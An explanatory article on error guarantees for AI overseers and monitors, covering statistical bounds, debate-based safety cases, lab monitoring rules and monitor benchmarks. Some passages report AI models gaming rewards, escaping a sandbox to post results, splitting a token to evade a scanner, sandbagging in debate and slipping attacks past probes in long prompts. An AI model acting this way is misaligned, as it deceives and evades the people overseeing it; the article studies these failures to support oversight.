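# Reliability and coverage guarantees for AI oversight systems

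## What does a reliability guarantee for an overseer say?

In AI safety, an overseer is a person, model or procedure that judges what an AI system produces or does, either to train the system or to stop harmful actions. A reliability guarantee for an overseer is a statement that its errors stay within a bound, for stated inputs and under stated assumptions. Such guarantees matter most where the overseer could not have done the work itself, because rechecking the work then does little to reveal its mistakes.

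Research on that situation is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has changed. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The later meaning has largely replaced the earlier one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

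A company might have a strong model write changes to its software and a weaker model that it trusts accept or reject each change before it is merged. A change is flawed if it opens a security hole, whether by accident or by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a similar control on the company's internal agents, automated review of infrastructure code changes before they merge. In a similar experiment, described in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used weaker overseers to constrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent on a modified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. The rate of violations was close to the target they had chosen.

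The reviewer could supply training feedback, with its verdicts serving as the reward from which the coding model learns, or it could monitor a finished system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) frames scalable oversight as the first job, the problem of providing accurate training supervision. The second is closer to the definition of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed. The two jobs overlap somewhat, since Gaube and colleagues also include the designer who watches for drift over many tasks and eventually retrains the system.

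When a deployed reviewer misses a flaw, one flaw gets through, but a training reviewer that misses a flaw rewards it, and the coding model learns to produce more like it. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. Among other things, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that had never mentioned one. A training overseer therefore helps shape the inputs it will later judge, which complicates any guarantee that averages over inputs.

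Most of the theory is about training protocols, but the overseers in daily use are mostly monitors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the labs do run separate models that read transcripts of agents' actions after the fact and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers.

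### The parts of a guarantee

A reliability guarantee for an overseer has five parts: a property, a set of inputs, a bound, a source of randomness and some assumptions. Changing any of them changes the claim. For example, a guarantee for a code reviewer might be that if changes arrive with the same frequencies as in last year's code history, and engineers labelled the flaws in that history correctly, the reviewer accepts a flawed change with probability at most 1%. The property is that flawed changes stay out, the inputs are changes like last year's, the bound is 1%, the randomness is in which change happens to arrive, and the assumptions are that the labels are right and that this year resembles last year. "The reviewer is 99.9% reliable" is not yet a guarantee because it leaves most of these parts unspecified.

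The source of randomness is the easiest part of the guarantee to overlook. In the sentence above, "probability at most 1%" is a probability over inputs. The reviewer could therefore accept one particular flawed change every time anyone submits it, provided such changes are rare.

The randomness can instead come from the overseer's own choices. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organizer checking whether a schedule produced by a language model is free of conflicts. The schedule has to satisfy J requirements, and the organizer picks one uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. This probability comes only from the organizer's random choice, so the bound holds for every bad schedule and needs no assumption about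 how often bad schedules occur.

A third source is the calibration data, the labelled examples that developers use to set an overseer's threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's guess into a set of candidate answers, guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on classifying images of colon tissue, with a target of 90% and repeated calibration on sets of only ten cases. The mean over calibration sets exceeded 90%, as the theory requires, but in 19% of the calibrations the prediction sets contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. This shortfall disappeared once the calibration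 sets held 200 cases. A company that calibrates its code reviewer once and then runs it for a year relies on a single calibration set, so its reviewer may fall short of the target all year even though the average over possible sets meets it.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Write err(x) for the probability that the overseer gives the wrong verdict on input x, over whatever randomness remains when x stays fixed.

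An average-case guarantee bounds the error rate over an input distribution D, which is a description of how often each possible input occurs:

E[err(X)] ≤ ε, where X is a random draw from D.

A per-input guarantee attaches a bound to one particular input:

err(x) ≤ ε(x), for this x.

If the overseer is deterministic and each input has one right verdict, err(x) can only be 0 or 1, so any per-input bound below 1 proves that the verdict on x is correct. Fractional per-input bounds need randomness from somewhere else, such as the organizer's random check.

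A worst-case guarantee applies one bound to a whole class C of inputs, however rare some of them are:

err(x) ≤ ε, for every x in C.

The soundness result of Zhang and colleagues is of this kind. It bounds the probability of accepting each false claim, not an average over tasks, and holds whatever strategy the model uses. It requires a justified bound on how often each check passes a false claim, which users of the result have to establish for each application.

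A long-run guarantee concerns a sequence of decisions. Let ℓₜ be the loss from decision t, on a scale from 0 to 1:

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)/n ≤ α + c/n, for every sequence of inputs.

The constant c matters less as n grows. Overman and Bayati obtain a guarantee of this form from a rule that makes the overseer stricter after each loss and slightly more lenient after each safe step. The guarantee holds for inputs from any source, including an adversary, but it requires the overseer to observe its losses soon after they happen and to have some setting strict enough to stop them. For a code reviewer, the first condition is the harder one to meet because a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

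A worst-case guarantee over C implies an average-case guarantee for every distribution on C. An average-case guarantee for one distribution does not imply a worst-case guarantee, and data alone is not enough to get from one to the other. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) cites proofs from 2012 that no conformal method can give a per-input guarantee from a finite calibration set without assumptions about the data.

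### Soundness and completeness

An overseer that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two directions. Soundness is a bound on the chance of accepting something false or harmful, and completeness is a bound on the chance of rejecting something true or harmless. For the code reviewer:

P(accept x) ≤ δ for every flawed x, and P(reject x) ≤ γ for every clean x.

Neither δ nor γ is informative on its own. A reviewer that rejects everything is perfectly sound (δ = 0) but useless (γ = 1), and one that accepts everything has δ = 1 and γ = 0. A reviewer that never reads the code and accepts at random with probability q has δ = q and γ = 1 − q. The two errors add up to exactly 1 for every overseer that ignores its input, so a pair of bounds is evidence of judgment only when their sum is below 1.

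Reducing the chance of accepting bad work tends to raise the chance of rejecting good work, and vice versa. Suppose the conference schedule has 20 requirements and the organizer makes 60 random checks, rejecting at the first failure. A schedule with a conflict passes all 60 with probability at most (19/20)⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. But if the organizer also sees a nonexistent conflict in 1% of checks, a good schedule passes with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the review rejects nearly half of the good schedules. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a limit for each error and look for numbers of checks that meet both, though for some reviewers no such number exists.

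In formal domains, both errors can be tiny. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes six families of tasks with a soundness error below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. The verifiers for five of the six never reject an honest proof of a true claim, and the sixth does so with probability under one in ten billion. These bounds apply only to claims that meet each task's stated conditions. A language model acting as overseer has no such bounds. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a model working near the limit of its competence may both reject good arguments and accept bad ones. The difference in accuracy between answers a verifier model accepted and those it rejected collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

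### Ten failures in ten thousand

Suppose the company tests its reviewer on 10,000 changes, of which 1,000 are flawed and 9,000 are clean. The reviewer gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. All 10 have flaws in the build scripts, the code that assembles the product for release. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts every flaw of that type and is right about everything else.

The reviewer meets an average-case guarantee. Its true error rate could be somewhat above the measured 0.1%, but an exact binomial calculation puts it below 0.17% with 95% confidence, as long as the changes in use resemble those in the test. However, the overall error rate understates how often the reviewer misses flawed changes. Soundness concerns only flawed changes, and the reviewer missed 10 of 1,000, or 1%. If those 10 had been the only flawed changes in a test of the same size, a reviewer that accepted everything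 would also have had an error rate of 0.1%.

The overseer has no worst-case guarantee over the class of all changes, because err(x) = 1 for any flaw in a build script. It has a perfect guarantee over the class that excludes build scripts, but only someone who already knows about the blind spot can define the class that way. The 0.1% figure also doesn't show that error is zero on almost all inputs and certain on flawed build scripts.

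Colombo proves a bound on per-input error for conformal predictors. The proof uses Markov's inequality, and the same argument applies to any average error rate. If the average error is at most α, then for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have a per-input error of at most α/δ. (Here δ is a share of inputs and is unrelated to soundness.) With α = 0.1% and δ = 1%, at least 99% of changes have an error of at most 10%. With δ = 0.1%, the bound for at least 99.9% of changes is 100%, which rules nothing out. The build-script flaws make up 0.1% of the test, which is the share at which the average no longer limits the per-input error.

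The error rate rises if build-script flaws become more common. When they make up a share p of incoming changes, the error rate is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If their share goes from one change in a thousand to one in twenty, the error rate goes from 0.1% to 5%, even though the reviewer has not changed. A difference between the inputs an overseer was trained or tested on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. It can have ordinary causes, such as a team spending a month reworking its release process. It can also come from the coding model, if training has rewarded build-script flaws because the reviewer always let them pass, and then p has no obvious upper limit below 1. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the same limitation in any attempt to secure acceptable behaviour by making it part of the training objective. The result is an average-case guarantee,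 which no longer holds when deployment differs from training.

The test gives no long-run guarantee either. If someone reported each flaw promptly, an overseer using Overman and Bayati's feedback rule would respond to the surge by growing stricter until average losses fell back to the target. It would probably reject many clean changes on the way. A target of 0.1% still permits about ten flaws in every 10,000 changes, and all of them could be in the build scripts. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the company can repair the damage from one bad release.

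### Three meanings of "coverage"

A guarantee's coverage is the class of inputs for which it holds. The reviewer's perfect worst-case guarantee covers every change except those with flaws in build scripts.

Statisticians use "coverage" differently. Conformal coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the right answer, whereas the coverage of a guarantee is the class of inputs it applies to. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a population with two subgroups in which the prediction sets miss the answer too often in one and too seldom in the other, while the overall figure stays on target. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) says that conformal coverage holds for the average case and not for the worst. A "90% coverage guarantee" in this literature therefore means that prediction sets contain the right answer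 at least 90% of the time on average, not that the guarantee applies to 90% of inputs.

Companies that run monitors use "coverage" in a third sense, to mean the share of activity that the overseer examines. GovAI asks them to publish that share for each type of deployment. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates at which the company's monitors sampled internal traffic: all of one common kind of agent traffic, 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools, and 0.02% of the rest. According to the commentary, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a flawless monitor sampling at random would read only one in 500 harmful transcripts. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built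 on its frontier models.

The chance of catching a harmful action is the monitoring coverage (the share of harmful actions that the monitor examines) times the share of those examined that it recognizes as harmful. The code reviewer examines every change, so its monitoring coverage is 100%, but it recognizes no flaws in build scripts, so its chance of catching one is zero.

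## How reliable does an overseer have to be?

Suppose an overseer fails on one query in a million, and the system it judges handles a million queries a day. The overseer will fail about once a day on average, and if failures are independent, only about 37% of days will pass without one. The reliability an overseer needs therefore depends on how many queries it judges and how much harm each failure does.

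Standards for other dangerous technologies often count failures per hour or per year of operation. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a study of weak models overseeing stronger ones, gives two US figures: damage to a nuclear reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years, and a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour for civilian aircraft. Federal Aviation Administration guidance for airliner designers is much stricter, accepting a failure that could destroy the aircraft only if it is rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

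To match the reactor figure of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the overseer in the example would need a far lower error rate. At 365 million queries a year, it could fail only once in 3.65 trillion queries. That requirement is too strict, because a failure does serious damage only if the system was attempting something harmful at the time. If the system attempts a catastrophic action on one query in a million, the overseer can miss one attempt in 3.65 million and still meet the standard. A company that can't put an upper limit on how often its system misbehaves has to plan for the stricter rate of one in 3.65 trillion.

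### When no single decision matters much

Some deployments can tolerate a failure a day. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The definition rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can do irreversible damage.

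Distribution shift is much less serious when the stakes are low. Developers can train on the decisions that come up, so they don't have to anticipate the difficult ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new data eventually corrects it. If flaws in build scripts surged, the code reviewer that accepts all of them would let them do damage until engineers noticed and retrained it. That is tolerable if the damage is small and reversible.

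Christiano expresses the goal as a bound on regret, the total utility lost compared with an aligned system making the same series of decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is

total regret ≤ O(ρk√T),

where O( ) hides a constant factor.

Christiano's argument starts from a run in which the aligned system makes every decision. He replaces its first decision with the one the real system made, then the second, and so on. After T replacements the result is the real run, so the total regret is the sum of T single-step losses, each at most ρ. This turns a question about long-run consequences into a standard problem in online learning, where a learner takes a loss at each step and adjusts. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, stochastic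 gradient descent provably keeps the sum of losses within the bound when the aligned system it is compared with stays fixed. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that if good solutions are hard to find in training, this should hold back both the aligned and unaligned systems.

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound over a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, an average loss of 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound rises to 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000, but the average falls to 0.01. The bound is uninformative for short deployments because the total loss over T decisions can never exceed ρT, and with k = 100 the formula gives a tighter limit only after 10,000 decisions.

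All of this assumes a perfect training signal, which no real overseer supplies. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest a version of the bound with a second term for the errors that remain after training:

total regret ≤ O(ρk√T + ρε′T),

where ε′ is the share of cases that the trained system still gets wrong. Divided by T, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays at ρε′. With ε′ = 1% and the numbers above, the average loss is 0.11 per decision after a million decisions and 0.02 after 100 million, and it never falls below 0.01. Past 100 million decisions, most of the loss comes from errors that further training on the same signal doesn't remove. In a low-stakes setting, then, the overseer has to be accurate enough that its errors, averaged over the decisions that actually occur, leave a tolerable ρε′.

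A system can cause harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the individual steps, the situation can still deteriorate gradually, and an overseer with a consistent bias would approve each step.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Developers send a question to the agent, which runs in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre. The developers train the agent by debate, in which two AI systems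 argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner.

The argument rests on four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat larger fraction ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

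Online training, which continues while the system is in use, supports the third claim. Debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward as before. They apply a stricter test to the finished paper: a checker model debates it n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They argue that sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million.

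Most of that reassurance comes from independence. An agent that behaved perfectly for 99 runs could take 100 bad actions in the hundredth and still have an overall error rate of 0.1%. The sketch therefore needs each run to be isolated from the others, which is one purpose of the resets. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the resets, or might coordinate across runs without communicating because each run uses the same model.

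They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. One missing piece is an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward by leaving good strategies untried. A model might deliberately avoid some strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, a debater could always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The training curve would then flatten as if the model had reached equilibrium, but the first claim would be false.

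Buhl and colleagues list several ways to check whether a debater is holding back, though they expect to need new methods that examine a model's internals. In one, developers freeze one debater and train its opponent further against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't drop much, that is evidence that it wasn't holding back. Exploration guarantees are much less useful when the reward is wrong, because a model that explores thoroughly will then find better ways to exploit the errors.

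The second claim needs a debate protocol in which obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly find, do not win. It also needs good human input. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but their systematic ones don't. A judge who is wrong 5% of the time at random may do less harm than one who is wrong 1% of the time, always on the same kind of question. Developers can compare judges' decisions with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but judges who do well there may not do well on questions that nobody can check. The sketch also uses a model to simulate the human judges, so developers have to bound the systematic errors of both the judges and the simulation. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they have no figure for how low the systematic error must be.

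### When one mistake is enough

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition. If Z is 1 in the example above, the chance of at least one bad action in a run is 63%. The third claim fails too, because a correction after the damage can't keep the system safe. A model that behaved well in training only to avoid modification could act differently in use. The first two claims might still hold, but they describe the error rate in training.

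Buhl and colleagues suggest evaluating candidate actions before the agent carries them out, which might repair the third claim and would partly repair the fourth. They also hope that human judges make fewer errors where the consequences are worse, so that the errors they do make are minor, but an adversary would search for the serious cases that judges still get wrong.

A worst-case guarantee, covering every kind of mistake on every input, would solve the problem but looks out of reach. In 2018 Christiano proposed aiming for a weaker guarantee. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something unfamiliar and performs poorly, from malign failures, in which it still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. The code reviewer would fail benignly if it accepted a flaw because it didn't know the programming language, and malignly if it recognized the flaw but accepted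 it to help the coding model.

Christiano asks for worst-case reliability only against malign failures, which consistently push the world away from what people value and are dangerous even without any other hazardous technology. Benign failures can also be disastrous when the stakes are high, but he doubts that eliminating them is necessary or possible. He thinks malign failures may also be easier to rule out, because a model trained by gradient descent becomes competent only at things it practises in training. The machinery for a malign failure should therefore be active on the training data, where researchers can look for it.

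Christiano acknowledges that the line between benign errors and competent pursuit of the wrong goal is not sharp. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A slightly wrong prediction looks like a benign error, but the search leads the system to competently pursue the wrong goal. Christiano hoped that building systems to remain open to correction would sharpen the distinction, but he called that hope highly speculative.

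OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that is just as hard to classify. OpenAI told a model to post its results on a training benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. It competently pursued something OpenAI had not wanted, though this may have begun as confusion between the two sets of instructions.

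A capable system looking for ways past its overseer can also exploit a benign gap in the overseer's knowledge to do something malign. In another case from the same document, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them as the program ran, so the scanner never saw it whole. A worst-case guarantee limited to the overseer's own malign failures would not have covered this, because the scanner's failure was benign.

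### What OpenAI requires of its own oversight

OpenAI's published requirements mostly concern what its monitors must watch and how fast people must respond. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability, the requirement covers every use with tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. The document sets no maximum miss rate.

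The most recent statement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers of protection: alignment, containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In research, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce, and a central control can stop their output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

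The same report describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured network service. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. The 35-second limit starts at the order to halt, so it doesn't cover the time people take to decide.

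These rules affect the quantities in Christiano's bound other than the error rate. Sandboxes reduce ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause. Fast alerts and halts reduce the number of decisions a system can make before someone intervenes, much as a smaller k does. The only numerical limit 日本時事新聞 reports from the November document is 35 seconds for a halt, and it reports no error rate for the monitors.

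OpenAI's July document on long-horizon models describes testing new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists further tests of its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. A detection rate from such tests would be an estimate for the cases tested. A reliability requirement would also have to state the lowest rate the company will accept.

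OpenAI's broader policies set numerical thresholds for harm but leave the acceptable probability to judgment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It permits deployment when the remaining risk, after safety margins, is within "acceptable levels". The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Neither phrase can be converted into an error rate for an overseer.

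In September 2026 OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That complexity would also limit how long any measured error rate stayed valid.

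## What goes wrong when an overseer was trained or tested on too narrow a range of inputs?

How long a measured error rate stays valid depends on how far the inputs move from those in the test. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in testing and q(x) its frequency in use. With err(x), as before, for the chance of a wrong verdict on x, the error rate in use is

Σ q(x) err(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) err(x).

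Call the largest value of q(x)/p(x) C. Putting C in place of every ratio can only increase the sum, so

error in use ≤ C × error in testing.

With a test error of 0.1% and C = 500, the error in use can be as high as 50%. The code reviewer that accepts every flaw in a build script would reach this limit if those flaws went from 0.1% of changes to 50%. If its errors were instead on inputs that did not become more common, its error rate would not rise, however large C was.

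If an input occurs in use but never in testing, p(x) = 0, so C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error rate. This is a serious problem for code and text, because most code changes and conversations are unique. C becomes usable only when someone sorts inputs into kinds, such as build scripts and database queries, and assumes that the error rate within each kind stays the same. That assumption can easily fail. If this year's database flaws are subtler than last year's, the error rate can rise even though each kind is as common as before.

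The largest ratio can also be too pessimistic. Suppose one kind of input goes from one in a million to 500 in a million. C is 500 and the bound is 50% again, although the new inputs make up only 0.05% of what the overseer sees. An average ratio handles this case better. Let A be the mean of q(x)/p(x) over inputs in use. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

error in use ≤ √(A × error in testing).

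Here A is about 1.25, and the bound falls to 3.5%. When build-script flaws make up half of all changes, A is about 250 and the bound is still 50%.

### Failures unlike those in training

Production monitors are trained on so much safety data that researchers struggle to find a kind of failure the training didn't cover. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training monitors on deliberately narrow data. Their main monitor was a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, in this case using about 85,000 labelled conversations. They set its threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure excluded from the training set.

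They also added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures perplexity, which is how surprising a conversation is to a language model trained on the safe examples. The other measures how far the guard model's internal activations lie from those that familiar safe text produces. A weighted sum combines these scores with the guard model's own. For monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, the shares of unsafe conversations caught were:

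| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

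The averages that Feng and colleagues report, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar failures. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the guard model caught 31.3% and the combination caught 39.2%. None of the seven occurred in training, so C is infinite for all of them, yet the detection rate ranged from 83% to zero. An infinite C means that the test result can't be used to predict performance, so it doesn't imply that the overseer will fail.

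The guard model does poorly on tools because it learned to treat calls to outside tools as safe. In its training data, these calls always succeeded and the label was always "safe". In the test conversations, a call fails and the assistant claims that it worked. Perplexity helps little because it is averaged over the whole conversation, and only a few words are unusual.

The detectors also flagged harmless text because it was unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both detectors added it flagged 97.8%. An overseer that abstained on everything unfamiliar would therefore have passed nearly all of these conversations to someone else. Developers can fix such a problem with little extra data once they notice it. With only the activation detector added, the false-alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6% after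 the detector's training data included 20 Swahili conversations.

More varied training data helped less reliably. Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate models, each trained on one of those six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six models flagged it. If variety itself taught a general notion of misbehaviour, the single model should have caught more. It caught far more hidden tool use and scheming, but about as many failures of most other kinds. Larger models also did better. Production monitors train on far more kinds of failure than these models did, so the drop in this experiment is a poor estimate of the drop in production monitors.

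### Attacks buried in long prompts

Averaging causes a similar weakness in activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Probes add little computation because the model already produces these activations as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on shorter prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed such requests before, after or between whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

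A probe that averages a score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10.0% and 87.9%. To see why averaging fails on long prompts, suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

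The team's chosen probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Trained without any long prompts, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Using a maximum can cause false alarms on longer prompts because they contain more harmless tokens that might score highly. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing its misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

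Both remedies depend on knowing that length is the problem. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

### Optimizing against the overseer

In these experiments the researchers chose the new inputs, but when an overseer supplies a training signal, they come from the system being trained. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploiting such an overseer is part of that system's training objective.

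Selecting among a model's answers can exploit an overseer's errors even without any training. This can happen in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person, picks the one it scores highest. Suppose a coding model has to repair a program that fails a test. In 90% of attempts it writes an ordinary fix worth 0.5, in 9.9% it writes an excellent fix worth 0.8, and in 0.1% it deletes the test, which is worth 0. The reward model scores both kinds of fix correctly but gives the deletion a score of 1. Its mean squared error on the coding model's usual output is only 0.001.

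| Answers sampled (N) | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Drawing more samples helps at first, because an excellent fix is more likely to be among them, but eventually does harm as a deletion becomes more likely to appear too. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as common as it was, so C is at most N. With 1,000 samples, the deletion is 632 times as common as it was.

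Choosing answers more carefully doesn't remove the difficulty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit that applies to every method of selecting answers with an imperfect reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's answers. Regret here is measured in true reward against some better policy, and A is the average frequency ratio between that policy's answers and the original model's. For any selection method and any A from 16 up to the largest that the original model allows, there is a case with that ε², and a better policy whose ratio is at most A, in which

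regret ≥ ¼ √(A ε²).

With ε² = 0.001 and A = 250, the worst-case regret is at least 0.125. Many reward models with a small error will do better, but a small error doesn't guarantee that when the best answers are rare in the original model's output. Huang and colleagues designed a sampling method whose guarantee matches this limit up to a constant factor. The method restricts how far the chosen answers can move from the original model's, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

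A similar bound applies to systems that act over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxy rewards, which stand in for what people want and correlate with it during ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drove much as people do. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

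Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and let A now compare how often the new and the ordinary policy reach each situation and take each action. With gains in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(A − 1))].

If r = 0.9 and the proxy gain is 2, then A = 5 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.25. With A = 26, the bound is −0.2, which does not rule out a loss. The theorem requires that everything the new policy does also happens sometimes under the ordinary one. Otherwise A is infinite, as it is for an input that never appeared in testing. In the traffic simulation, training on speed alone reduced the true reward from −2,280 to −57,380, while adding a penalty based on A raised it to −1,150.

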